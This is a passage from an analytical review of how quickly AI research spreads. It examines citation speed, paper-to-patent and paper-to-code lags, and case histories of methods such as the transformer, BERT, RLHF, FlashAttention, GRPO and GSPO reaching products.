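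An early peak may also reflect early abandonment. If 100 papers use one model in its first year, 200 in its second and 50 in its third, it peaks sooner than a model used by 100, 200 and 300. Yet scientists took up both models at the same rate in the first two years. Time to peak depends on how long scientists keep using a model as well as how quickly they adopt it.

Other work suggests that scientists are falling behind in the size of the AI models they use. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined the use of AI models in half a million papers. In 2015, the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average model developers were building. By 2024, this had reversed, and the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists used. A small model may be new, so this doesn't necessarily mean that scientists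 are using older models. Still, scientists' use of AI has grown rapidly without rapid adoption of the largest models.

### Possible causes

Li and colleagues suggest that preprints, shared code and standard benchmarks sped up citation in computer vision, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

Of the possible reasons for faster uptake, preprints have the best evidence. They allow earlier citation because other researchers can read a paper while it is still under review. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found that in astronomy, 27.7% of the preprints of articles in one leading journal received their first citation before the journal published the article.

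Preprints may also attract more citations once everyone can read the paper, but this is less clear. In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) studied 4,392 papers accepted at leading computer science conferences and also posted on arXiv. They adjusted for the conference, the authors' fame and the time on arXiv, and found that papers posted before acceptance received 65% more citations in the following calendar year than those posted afterwards.

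Feldman and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish cause. Authors may post their strongest work first, and the model didn't include a measure of paper quality. If early access were the main reason, papers that had been on arXiv longer should have gained more citations, but the effect of extra time was too small to distinguish from zero. That weakens the case for early access but doesn't settle it, because papers posted before acceptance have usually also been online longest, and it is hard to separate the two effects in a regression.

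Researchers should start the clock when the preprint appears, to avoid false speed-ups, but the result then leaves out the months that a preprint saves. A paper that reaches 25 citations 700 days after posting has the same score whether its authors posted it at once or waited seven months for the conference, even though other teams could start work on it seven months earlier in the first case.

There is little evidence on whether sharing code speeds up adoption. Trišović found weak signs that scientists use a model more if its developer offers it through an online interface, but access had no clear effect on how long use took to peak. She couldn't properly compare open with closed models because 53 of the 55 models in that analysis were open. Shared code probably saves time for teams reusing a method, but none of these studies measures how much.

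Benchmarks may speed up the adoption of new work because a shared test lets a second team check a new method quickly and publish a comparison. Consistent with this, computer vision has well-known benchmarks and showed the largest speed-up among top papers. But the number of computer vision preprints also rose 22-fold between 2013 and 2022, so the field's growth could also explain the speed-up. A better test would compare topics within computer vision before and after each acquired a common benchmark.

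Social media could speed up citation by helping researchers find new papers among thousands. *Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 8,000 papers shared on X by two people with large followings, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. It matched each paper with another from the same year and venue that had a similar abstract. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Because the matched papers came out in the same year, more citations also mean faster citation.

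Sharing may still not be the cause of the citation gap. Conference reviewers had given the shared and unshared papers similar scores, which suggests similar quality, but scores were available for only 991 of the 8,525 pairs. Weissburg and colleagues also didn't match papers by author, so the authors' fame could explain part of the gap. They cite earlier randomised trials in which tweeting about papers had no significant effect on citations, but the accounts in those trials had much smaller audiences, so the results don't rule out an effect here.

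### Recency in industry-funded papers

Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded AI papers cite only slightly newer work than other AI papers. In conference papers from 2018 to 2022, references averaged 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers, 4.92 in papers with other funding and 5.03 in papers with none. The gap between the first and last averages is about three months. It might be much larger if companies were unusually quick to pick up new findings. Differences in topic could produce the gap, since papers without funding may include more theory, where older results stay relevant.

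Industry-funded papers also cite one another more than the citation patterns of other papers would predict, by about two percentage points. Gnewuch and Ruas describe this as growing insularity, but their own comparison shows that papers with public or non-profit funding, and those with no funding, cite their own group at even higher rates than expected. Industry funding therefore doesn't seem to make papers unusually insular.

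Research in companies and universities has become more alike. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared NLP papers published by the two groups between 2000 and 2022. The methods, tools and datasets named in their papers became more similar, as did the texts themselves, especially after major technical changes. Citations between the two groups also became more balanced. Company researchers who publish therefore appear to work with much the same new methods as academics, at much the same time. These data don't cover engineers who build products but never publish.

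### How much of the speed-up remains

The strongest evidence of change covers about 2013 to 2020. AI papers began citing much more recent work, while citing habits in most other areas of computer science changed little, and right-censoring can't explain this. Papers from the 2010s also reached 25 citations sooner, and most had at least five years to do so. A larger field would produce both results even if individual researchers took up new papers no faster than before.

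Preprints are the clearest reason to think that researchers do start sooner. They let other teams read a paper up to about seven months before its conference, and the astronomy data show that people use such head starts. The evidence for further acceleration since 2020 is weak because reference ages had levelled off by 2022, recent citation times are incomplete, and the 27% yearly shortening for language models is too uncertain to use as a rate. The evidence therefore supports a gain in access of some months, and most of the rest of the measured speed-up may come from having many more people at work.

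## How long does an AI paper take to reach a patent or a code repository?

AI papers cited in patents are between 10 and 17 years old on average, depending on the branch of AI. Public code repositories appear much sooner, for many papers within about a year. Neither figure measures the commercialisation lag, and the patent figures have too many flaws to show whether that lag is getting shorter. The best measurements of the full lag come from company surveys that predate modern AI.

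### From finding to sale in other industries

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. For those they believed would have come at least a year later, or never, without recent academic research, the executives gave the time from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction. The average was 7.0 years, with a standard error of about 0.6. Information processing, the industry closest to AI, also averaged 7.0 years, while instruments averaged 4.2 and metals 9.8.

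Mansfield measured the lag to first commercial introduction, the same end point as in Li and colleagues' claim. But he counted from the year researchers obtained the finding, or the last finding if the product needed several. Counting from publication would have given a somewhat shorter lag.

Mansfield also shortened the average by counting only research from the fifteen years before a product appeared. This may not have mattered much, because an earlier study by Gellman, which he cites, had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. A more serious limitation is that the 7.0-year average covers only the roughly 11% of the firms' new products that depended on recent academic research in this way. Another 8% had very substantial help from it, and those took 6.4 years.

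Mansfield also found that larger firms tended to have longer lags, by about 0.4 years for each extra billion dollars of annual sales. He thought this was consistent with the view that development takes longer in large firms.

Mansfield (1998), an update to *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986–1994 and found that academic research contributed to a very similar share of new products. According to AcaWiki's summary of the update, the lag from academic finding to product sale had become significantly shorter. If so, the lag was shrinking before AI researchers posted preprints in large numbers, so faster citation isn't necessary to explain a shorter lag.

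Economists have also estimated how science affects the productivity of whole industries. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, did this for the United States between 1949 and 1983. Adams (2005), in *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production*, explains that the approach treats accumulated past research as a stock of knowledge, which enters the equation for output alongside labour and machinery. A lag measured this way ends when productivity rises, which normally requires many firms to adopt the technology, so the lag should be longer than the time to a first sale.

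### From papers to patents across science

Patents offer far more data than surveys, but they don't record sales. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) used 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers to measure the distance from science to invention in citation links rather than years. As Liu, Amdaoud and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mapping the Links Between Science and Technology With Citations and Semantics*, a paper is at distance 1 if a patent cites it, at distance 2 if a paper at distance 1 cites it, and so on. About 80% of papers connect to a patent through such a chain, but only 10% of those are at distance 1, and the most common distance is 3.

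Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics was the furthest. This makes it more likely that inventors use computer science directly, but it doesn't mean they use it quickly. A thirty-year-old paper is still at distance 1 if a patent cites it.

In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso examined all American patents granted between 1976 and mid-2023 and found that the papers these patents cited were on average 10 years old when the inventors applied. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found an average of about 8 years in the 1990s and about 15 in 2018.

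Individual lags vary widely around these averages. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) covers 521,481 citations from European patents to papers, and allows for lags of 1 to 38 years when selecting uncited papers for comparison. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) notes that the lag differs greatly between sectors and that a ten-year study may be too short to capture it.

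The lag also depends on the field in which a discovery is used. Liu and colleagues found that discoveries in fields such as gene editing and quantum cryptography reached inventions in their own field sooner than inventions elsewhere. If AI follows the same pattern, a new method should appear in AI software patents before it appears in medical device patents.

### Lags in AI and human-computer interaction

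Cao and colleagues studied human-computer interaction, the field concerned with how people use computers and how to design interfaces for them. They searched American patents for citations to 23,432 papers published at four leading conferences up to 2018, and found 69,900. They then applied the same method to leading conferences in three areas of AI.

| Field | Conferences | Share of papers that a patent cites | Average age of the cited papers |
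|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | CHI, CSCW, UIST, UbiComp | 20% | 10.5 years |
| AI (general) | AAAI, IJCAI | 5% | 17 years |
| Language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 11% | 13 years |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 25% | 10 years |

The 17-year figure for general AI is weak evidence about current practice. AAAI and IJCAI are much older than the present boom, so patents can cite decades of their papers. The comparison also leaves out NeurIPS and ICLR, and its data stop before 2019. Computer vision may look faster partly because the field has grown faster, which gives inventors a younger literature to cite.

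It is also unclear whether Cao and colleagues measure to the date a patent was filed or the date it was issued, since they give both in different places. The difference matters because an American patent typically takes 24 to 30 months from filing to grant.

Cao and colleagues found that the lag between human-computer interaction papers and the patents that cite them has grown. The typical cited paper was about 5 years old in 1989 and 10 to 15 years old in 2014, depending on the conference. They suggest that the field may be becoming less efficient at passing its research to industry.

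But much of this increase could come from the age of the field. The papers studied start in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could cite only papers up to 9 years old. Suppose inventors always draw equally on available papers of every age up to 25 years. The typical cited paper would then be 4.5 years old in 1989. By 2014 inventors could draw on the full 25 years, and the typical cited paper would be 12.5 years old. That increase is close to the observed one, even though the inventors' behaviour stays the same.

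Cao and colleagues also found that the average age of the most recent paper each patent cited rose from less than 5 years to about 10. This seems to be better evidence of a slowdown, but the same assumption can account for the rise. The patents cite just over two of these papers each on average. If two citations were chosen in the same way, the newer one would be about 3 years old in 1989 and 8 in 2014. Comparing the share of each year's papers that a patent had cited within, say, five years of publication could separate a real slowdown from an ageing field.

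Among papers that a patent eventually cited, the first patent citation came an average of 7.5 years after publication, while citations from other papers peaked after an average of 5.7 years. Both averages are too low because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. For papers published before 2000, the averages were 10.4 and 7.5 years. Academic interest has therefore often begun to fade by the time a patent first cites a paper. If the differences between the two dates follow a bell curve, the reported statistics imply that the first patent citation came after the peak for about six papers in ten.

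The lag between paper and patent is much shorter when inventors cite their own papers. In recent years, it averaged less than 6.3 years for patents that cited their inventors' own work, but rose above 14.6 years for other patents. Slow diffusion can't explain the delay for inventors citing their own work, because they knew about the finding before anyone else could read it. Some of the difference between the two groups arises because people can cite their own work only within their own careers, and some of the delay in the first group comes from later patents that cite an inventor's older papers. Still, several years can evidently pass between a paper and a patent even when the inventor already knew of the work.

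### Responsible AI: eight years to a patent, one year to code

In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) studied 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability in AI. They report that these papers took an average of 1 year to reach a code repository and more than 8 years to reach a patent.

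Septiandri and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to measure the time to a paper's first patent citation. The estimator allows for recent papers that no patent has cited yet, but it can't estimate times beyond the period observed. The oldest papers date from 2015 and the patents end in 2022, so the researchers followed no paper for more than eight years and can't have observed an average longer than that. Only 97 of the 1,747 papers, or 5.6%, had a patent citation.

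The figure most likely refers to the point at which half of the papers have reached a patent, which is marked on the curves. If the curve hadn't reached that point when the data ended, "more than 8 years" is only a lower limit, and the true figure could be far higher. Suppose that each year, 1% of the papers without a patent citation receive their first one. After eight years, 92% would still have none, and it would take 69 years to reach the halfway point. Most papers probably never reach a patent, in which case the curve would never reach the halfway point.

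The repository results fit this reading. More than half of the papers on privacy, explainability and sustainability had a repository, compared with 47% of those on fairness and 42% of those on accountability. Fairness and accountability are also the two topics for which Septiandri and colleagues say the path to code can take more than 5 years.

The one-year figure for code is probably too short for AI papers in general. Septiandri and colleagues added 57,754 papers to their collection because a website already listed code for them, which raises the share of papers with repositories.

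A repository is also an early and modest sign of use. The measured time ends when someone on GitHub first copies the repository or stars it, which works like a bookmark. The median paper had only one repository, so much of this code probably came from the papers' own authors. The result therefore shows how soon working code became public and attracted some notice. A company could build on the code from then on, but the first star may just as well have come from a student.

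### Newer data on AI patents

To measure a lag for AI as a whole, researchers need to know which patents concern AI and which papers those patents cite. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) made identifying AI patents much more reliable by training a language model on hand-labelled patents. About 97% of the patents it selects concern AI, and it finds about 91% of all AI patents.

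Fang and colleagues applied a classifier that identifies AI patents to American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. AI patenting grew rapidly in both countries, and China has overtaken the United States in AI patents per year. Chinese AI inventors also rely more on advanced American knowledge than American inventors do on Chinese knowledge. These results describe the amount and direction of knowledge flow, but not the time from paper to patent. Combining the classifier with a dataset of patent-to-paper citations would let researchers calculate that lag for AI as a whole and track each year's papers separately.

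Studies that cover only a few years will struggle to measure the lag between papers and patents. Shababi (2026), in *Does AI-Driven Scientific Output Lead to Technological Innovation?*, used data from 2023 to 2025 to look for patents that cited AI-assisted research in biomedicine, materials science and energy. Only a portion of the research had led to technological applications. Because patents follow papers by several years, a three-year window would give that result even if most of the work were eventually useful. The study also concerns science done with the help of AI, not how fast AI methods themselves reach industry.

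### Why patents are a weak trace of products

Inventors cite papers in patents partly for legal reasons. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) explains that an American patent contains two sets of references with different purposes. Those on the front page are there mainly because everyone involved in the application must disclose to the patent office any earlier work they know of that could affect whether the invention counts as new and non-obvious. An applicant who hides such work may be unable to enforce the patent.

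The body of a patent must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and citing a paper there can save the inventor from describing a known technique. Inventors tend to be more involved in writing the body, while lawyers have more influence over the front page.

The citations on a patent's front page overlap little with those in its text. Bryan and colleagues extracted patent citations to articles in 244 journals and found that only 24% of the front-page citations also appeared in the text of the same patent, and only 31% of the in-text citations also appeared on the front page.

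They also compared patents with academic papers from the same research. The works cited in those papers appeared 68% to 138% more often in the patents' text than on their front pages, which suggests that citations in the text are better evidence of what inventors drew on. Front-page citations better predicted a patent's value, perhaps because firms search the literature more thoroughly for inventions they expect to be worth more.

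The duty of disclosure also applies to papers that applicants discover after completing the invention, so a lag measured from such a citation does not show when the knowledge reached the inventor. This problem may affect most of the patent-cited human-computer interaction papers in the study by Cao and colleagues. Patents cited 20.1% of the papers in the study but only 4.1% in their text, so about four fifths of the cited papers appeared only on front pages.

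Many patents also use science without citing it. Arts and Melluso found that 78% of American patents cite no paper. They searched the full text of patents for phrases that first appeared in the scientific literature, such as "monoclonal antibody" and "generative adversarial network", and found at least one in 95% of the patents without a citation. Sharing a phrase is weak evidence of influence, since an inventor can use a common term without having read the research. The reused phrases were on average 46 years old, which suggests that many had become ordinary technical vocabulary. But Arts and Melluso also cite surveys of inventors, in which between 30% and 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no papers.

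Ideas can also appear in patents before papers. Of the phrases that appeared in both, 43% appeared in a patent first. The true share may be lower because Arts and Melluso dated patents by filing and papers by publication, which gives patents a head start. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) notes that scientific papers seldom cite patents, so citations rarely reveal when ideas move from patents to papers.

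Even a patent that draws on a recent paper may become public long after the product goes on sale. Suppose a company reads a preprint in January 2024, applies for a patent in June and launches a product in September. The commercialisation lag is eight months. If the patent office grants the patent 24 to 30 months after filing, a researcher who uses the grant date will measure a lag of about two and a half to three years.

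A company can also sell software without patenting it. Liu and colleagues note that some inventions appear in papers instead of patents because the law doesn't allow a patent or the company prefers to publish for strategic reasons. A company may also keep its method secret or build the product on free code. These products never appear in patent data, and they could well include some of the fastest, since a team that downloads a working program has little reason to wait for a patent. If so, patent-to-paper lags would exaggerate how long AI research takes to reach customers.

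### A measure that puts patents years ahead of papers

In *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, Bin Ramli (2026) compared when papers and patents on the same topic were most numerous, to avoid relying on citations. He collected 20,000 arXiv preprints from 2016 to 2026 and 10,000 American patent records with filing dates from 2016 to 2025. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program sorted the texts into eight topics.

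For each topic, Bin Ramli counted the preprints and patents in every quarter. He then shifted one series against the other, by up to 40 quarters in either direction, to find the shift at which the two rose and fell together most closely. He calls this shift the "Commercialization Offset". It is positive when patents follow papers and negative when patents come first.

| Topic | Offset in quarters | Offset in years |
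|---|---|---|
| Statistical machine learning | −10 | −2.5 |
| Foundational model design | −13 | −3.3 |
| Data engineering and processing | −16 | −4.0 |
| Large language models | −18 | −4.5 |
| Computer vision and imaging | −19 | −4.8 |
| Artificial intelligence systems | −22 | −5.5 |
| Device and hardware architecture | −31 | −7.8 |
| Neural network layers | −32 | −8.0 |

Taken literally, these figures mean that patenting peaks two and a half to eight years before research does in every topic. Companies sometimes file a patent before they publish, but that would normally put the patent only months ahead of the paper.

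The limits of the sample are a more plausible explanation. Patent applications usually take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases, as Bin Ramli notes, so many recent ones are missing. Preprints appear almost at once, and his preprint sample runs into 2026, when the numbers jump because of how the source database was updated. If papers and patents on a topic grew at the same steady rate from 2016 to 2026, with no delay between them, but patent records became sparse after 2022, papers would seem to peak in 2026 and patents in 2022. The measure would then put patents about 16 quarters ahead of papers.

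The largest offsets also rest on very little data. A shift of 32 quarters pairs preprints from 2024–2026 with patents from 2016–2018 and leaves at most 11 quarters of overlap. Bin Ramli doesn't describe drawing either sample at random, so the quarterly counts may partly depend on the order of records in the source files.

He is fairly cautious about the result, calling it an alignment "within this specific streaming sample", but the measure's name implies more than the measure can show. It includes no data on products, and it compares peaks, whereas a commercialisation lag depends on first appearances. A topic's first paper could come five years before its first patent and the topic could still have a negative offset, if the number of papers kept rising after patents had peaked. A fairer comparison would use random samples, date patents by filing and stop at a year for which both sets of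 records are nearly complete.

Bin Ramli also tested whether growth in the number of papers predicts growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models. This matters for the claim about faster diffusion because a surge of papers might lead companies to invest more. Using a Granger test for each topic, he forecast the quarterly change in computing power from its changes in the previous two quarters, then checked whether adding the changes in the number of papers over those two quarters improved the forecast.

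The number of papers didn't significantly improve the forecast in any of the eight topics, with *p*-values from 0.14 for data engineering to 0.81 for large language models. This doesn't support the idea that a burst of papers leads companies to train larger models soon afterwards. But the test has only about forty quarters of data, and the largest training run in a quarter depends on the release schedules of a few companies. The test also uses paper counts from only the previous six months, which is less time than it usually takes to plan and build a data centre, so it could easily miss a slower effect.

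## How long did well-known AI methods take to reach the market?

Well-known AI methods have taken from a few days to about two and a half years to get from first paper to first documented product. The recent ones were quicker, but most were small changes to training that companies could add to models they were already selling. Well-known methods are also successes, while most published methods never reach even the common software libraries, so these lags are a poor guide to what happens to a typical paper.

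### A rule for dating a method

The measured time from paper to product for a single method can be long or short depending on which paper and which product are chosen, so the dates below follow one rule.

- The clock starts with the first public version of the paper that introduced the method.
- Reuse starts when people at another organisation publish work or code that builds on it.
- A common library is software that serves many methods, and that the authors didn't release just to accompany the paper.
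- A product counts from the day customers could use it, provided its maker has stated in writing that it contains the method. A free service counts, but downloadable code or model weights alone don't.

Some lags are longer because a release counts only if a written statement names the method. Microsoft (2018) announced in November 2018 that its translation service had new Chinese and German systems with "next generation neural net architectures". These were probably transformers, but the company didn't name the design, so the transformer's lag is measured to April 2019, when Microsoft's search engine Bing began using transformers. Counting the earlier release would cut the lag from 22 months to 17.

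| Method | First paper | Reuse by another group | Common library | First documented product | Months from paper to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Jun 2017 | Nov 2017 | Aug 2019 (PyTorch) | Apr 2019 (Bing) | 22 |
| BERT | Oct 2018 | Nov 2018 | Nov 2018 (Hugging Face) | Apr 2019 (Bing) | 6 |
| Human feedback for language models | Sep 2019 | 2020 | 2020 (TRL) | Jan 2022 (OpenAI's API) | 28 |
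| Latent diffusion | Dec 2021 | by Jul 2022 | Jul 2022 (Diffusers) | Aug 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | 8 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | by Mar 2023 | by Mar 2023 (PyTorch) | by May 2023 (Hugging Face's serving software) | 12 at most |
| GRPO | Feb 2024 | Sep 2024 | by Jan 2025 (TRL) | May 2024 (DeepSeek-V2) | 3 |
| Dynamic sampling | Mar 2025 | by Jun 2025 | Apr 2025 | by Jun 2025 (MiniMax-M1) | 3 at most |
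| GSPO | Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 (TRL) | Jul 2025 (Qwen3) | about 0 |
| GDPO | Jan 2026 | by Oct 2026 | Jan 2026 | none documented | – |
| Capsule networks | Oct 2017 | Dec 2017 | none | none documented | – |
| State-space models (S4) | Oct 2021 | Jun 2022 | Mar 2024 (Hugging Face) | May 2024 (AI21, Cartesia) | 31 |

"By" marks a latest possible date, since someone may have used the method earlier without documenting it.

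### The transformer: fast to copy, expensive to run

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text. Earlier translation models mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer relates every word to every other word at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The paper's English–French model took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs, so the cost of training one such model can't have been much of an obstacle for a large company.

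Other researchers were using the transformer within five months, and two early papers from the software company Salesforce were already about making it faster. Ahmed, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Weighted Transformer Network for Machine Translation*, changed the attention layers so that training took 15–40% less time to converge. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, used a transformer to train a second model that produces all the words of a translation in parallel, which cut the waiting time about tenfold with a small loss in quality.

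Slow models also delayed the products. In March 2018 Microsoft's researchers announced a system that matched human translators on Chinese news stories. Arul Menezes of Microsoft described it as "very big, very slow and very expensive", since the team had built it to see how good translation could get, not to sell it. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019) describes the company's work over the next fifteen months, until it made transformer-based models the default for nine languages on 17 June 2019.

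The main step was to train a small "student" model on translations made by a large "teacher". The student could then take the single best word at each step, whereas the teacher had to search through many possible continuations. Microsoft also found that the student did just as well if the transformer only read the original sentence and an older, simpler design wrote the translation. The first transformer that Microsoft's translation customers could be sure of using was therefore a hybrid of the two designs. Doubling the length of a translation only doubles the work of producing it in the older design, but roughly quadruples it with attention.

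Much of the remaining work was unrelated to the 2017 paper. Engineers removed bad examples from the training data and fixed the handling of capital letters and numbers (1,234,000 is written as 12,34,000 in Hindi). They also had to speed up training, because spending weeks on one model, as a research team can, is too slow for a translation service that needs more than twenty language pairs.

Microsoft expected to upgrade Custom Translator, the version that businesses adapt to their own vocabulary, during 2019, but the upgrade didn't start until August 2020 (Microsoft, 2020). By then the company had known the method for three years and had been selling it for more than a year.

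Bing had the same problem on a larger scale. It used BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on large amounts of text and released in late 2018 for others to adapt. Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* (2019) reports that even a cut-down BERT took 77 milliseconds per calculation on twenty processor cores. Bing needed more than a million calculations a second, so a single improvement to search would have required tens of thousands of servers. Moving to GPUs cut the time to 20 milliseconds. Rewriting the model for newer GPUs let one machine process 64 calculations in 6 milliseconds, about 800 times the original rate. Bing could then run the model on every search with about 2,000 machines.

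Google put BERT into its own search engine six months after Bing did. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*, dates the announcement to 25 October 2019, a year after the BERT paper and 28 months after the transformer paper. According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, the company ran many tests, and some BERT models were so demanding that it used its specialised AI chips to serve search results for the first time. At launch, the change affected about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

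Google's researchers invented both the transformer and BERT, so any delay in using BERT in Google's search engine can't have come from not knowing about them. Its rival, which had read about the method, seems to have used it in search first, although Google may have used it before saying so. Both companies say the obstacle was the cost of running the model for every search.

PyTorch added a standard transformer module on 8 August 2019 (*New Releases*, 2019), after both Microsoft products were on sale. Companies with strong engineers didn't need to wait for it, because Google had released working code alongside the paper and Microsoft's translation team maintained its own open-source toolkit. The module mattered more to teams without such engineers, who are probably under-represented among the makers of first products.

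OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (*ChatGPT*, 2022), more than five years after the transformer paper. That date is a poor measure of how long the transformer took to reach the market, because ChatGPT also needed much larger models and a second method, training on human feedback.

### Human feedback: the research needed customers

In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to video games and simulated robots in June 2017, and a team at OpenAI adapted it to language models in September 2019.

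People outside OpenAI could use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) early. *TRL* (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020) offered a free library for training language models with RLHF, based largely on OpenAI's 2019 work. But having the code didn't guarantee the same results. In October 2023, four years after OpenAI's original code, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) was still listing the details that engineers had to get right to reproduce the original learning curves.

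Computing power doesn't seem to explain the delay at OpenAI. The company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts the extra training at under 2% of the computation and data the original model needed. OpenAI lacked examples of what customers wanted. It collected them from people using an early version of the model, which it had released in January 2021, and hired workers to write good answers and rank the model's answers. OpenAI therefore needed a product on the market before it could finish the research that improved the product.

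The training also made models worse at some academic language tasks, which OpenAI mostly fixed by mixing in some of the original training data. The resulting InstructGPT models became the default for paying customers on 27 January 2022. OpenAI called this the first use of its alignment research (work on making models do what people intend) in a product. The team submitted the much-cited main paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), to arXiv on 4 March, five weeks after the release, so counting from the paper would give a negative time to market.

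The end date is also open to dispute. The January 2021 version had learned only from written examples, not from rankings. In January 2022, OpenAI noted that the models it was selling used a "slightly different training method" from the one it described. It later listed a successor sold on the same service as trained by copying highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning. On a strict reading, the first product was one of the models OpenAI released in late November 2022, and the lag was 38 months instead of 28. Counted from the 2017 paper on games and robots, it was 65 months.

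OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, using the same methods as InstructGPT and a new set of example conversations (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model finished training in early 2022. Most of a year then passed before the public could use the chatbot, even though a single company had the method, the model and the customers.

### Image generation and cheaper attention

Diffusion models create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Latent diffusion, from December 2021, does this on a compressed version of the picture, so each step takes much less computation. The public could use it eight months later as Stable Diffusion. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach led the project, building on their own earlier research. They already knew the method, but they still had to train a larger model,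 with help from groups such as LAION, which collects captioned images. They also let researchers try the model before the public.

Of the methods in the table, FlashAttention (May 2022) is the closest to a drop-in replacement. For a text of *n* words, a transformer calculates an *n* × *n* grid of attention scores, and the usual code wrote the whole grid to the GPU's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full grid. The result is the same apart from rounding, so an engineer can add FlashAttention to a finished model without retraining it.

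FlashAttention took about ten months to get from paper to the main version of PyTorch. It depends on code written for particular chips, and a general library has to work on other chips too, so PyTorch needed a way to choose between several versions of the calculation. By May 2023, Hugging Face was documenting FlashAttention's use in software that companies ran to serve language models to customers.

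### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI began selling o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, in September 2024, but it never published the training method, so the rule gives no lag. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish. Its researchers described GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, in February 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward *r* becomes an advantage

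A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one answer in four is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones get −0.6 each, so training makes the right answer more likely. GRPO doesn't need the second large model that earlier methods used to estimate how good an answer should be.

DeepSeek used GRPO in DeepSeek-V2, which it offered to customers three months after the paper that introduced the method. Its better-known reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed in January 2025, eleven months after the GRPO paper. DeepSeek published the R1 report at the same time as the product, so there was no lag for anything new in that report.

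Later methods mostly repair or adjust GRPO. If all four answers to a question are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Dynamic sampling, which researchers at ByteDance published in March 2025 as part of a method called DAPO, replaces such questions with others. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) found that 17 days after publication it was in a public framework, a library that teams use to train language models by reinforcement learning. Another company, MiniMax, reported in June 2025 that it had used dynamic sampling for its M1 model.

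GSPO, a training method that Alibaba's researchers posted on 24 July 2025, limits each update using the probability of a whole answer instead of one word at a time. This makes training steadier for models that use only some of their parts to process each word. GSPO reached the TRL library in three days and four more frameworks within a week. There was hardly any gap between paper and product at Alibaba, which was already using the method for its Qwen3 models, but the gap was longer for an outside company. Among the reports on large open-weight models that Pan read, GSPO first appears in the one for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a model from early 2026.

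Quick adoption in software frameworks doesn't always lead to a documented product. GDPO, a method for training on several rewards at once, appeared in January 2026, and a framework added it within seven days. By October, three of the seven frameworks that Pan tracked had it, but none of the 13 model reports mentioned it. Only nine months had passed, though, and some of those reports predate GDPO.

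### Were the later methods faster, or only easier to install?

The kind of method explains part of the difference. A new architecture requires training a new model and often rebuilding the system that runs it. The transformer took 22 months and state-space models took 31. Training recipes took between zero and 28 months. Human feedback was at the slow end because it needed paid workers and customers' questions, whereas GSPO changed a calculation inside training runs that were happening anyway. FlashAttention was the easiest to install and took at most a year.

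Methods also seem to reach the market sooner when their inventors have a product that can use them. DeepSeek and Alibaba were already selling models when their researchers developed GRPO and GSPO, respectively. But Google developed BERT and owned a search engine, and it still didn't use BERT in search before Microsoft did. The hard part was running the model for everyone who searches the web.

A fair test of whether methods now reach the market faster would compare similar ones. BERT, a 2018 training recipe released with a ready-made model, took six months, which is close to the three months that GRPO and dynamic sampling took. Installing BERT in a search engine was also a much bigger job than changing how a training program picks its questions. Among architectures, the later one took longer. There are too few cases here to estimate a trend, but the shorter times of recent methods can be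 explained without one, because the recent methods in the table are mostly smaller changes.

The recent lags are also short partly because of right-censoring. A method published in July 2025 couldn't show a lag as long as human feedback's 28 months until November 2027.

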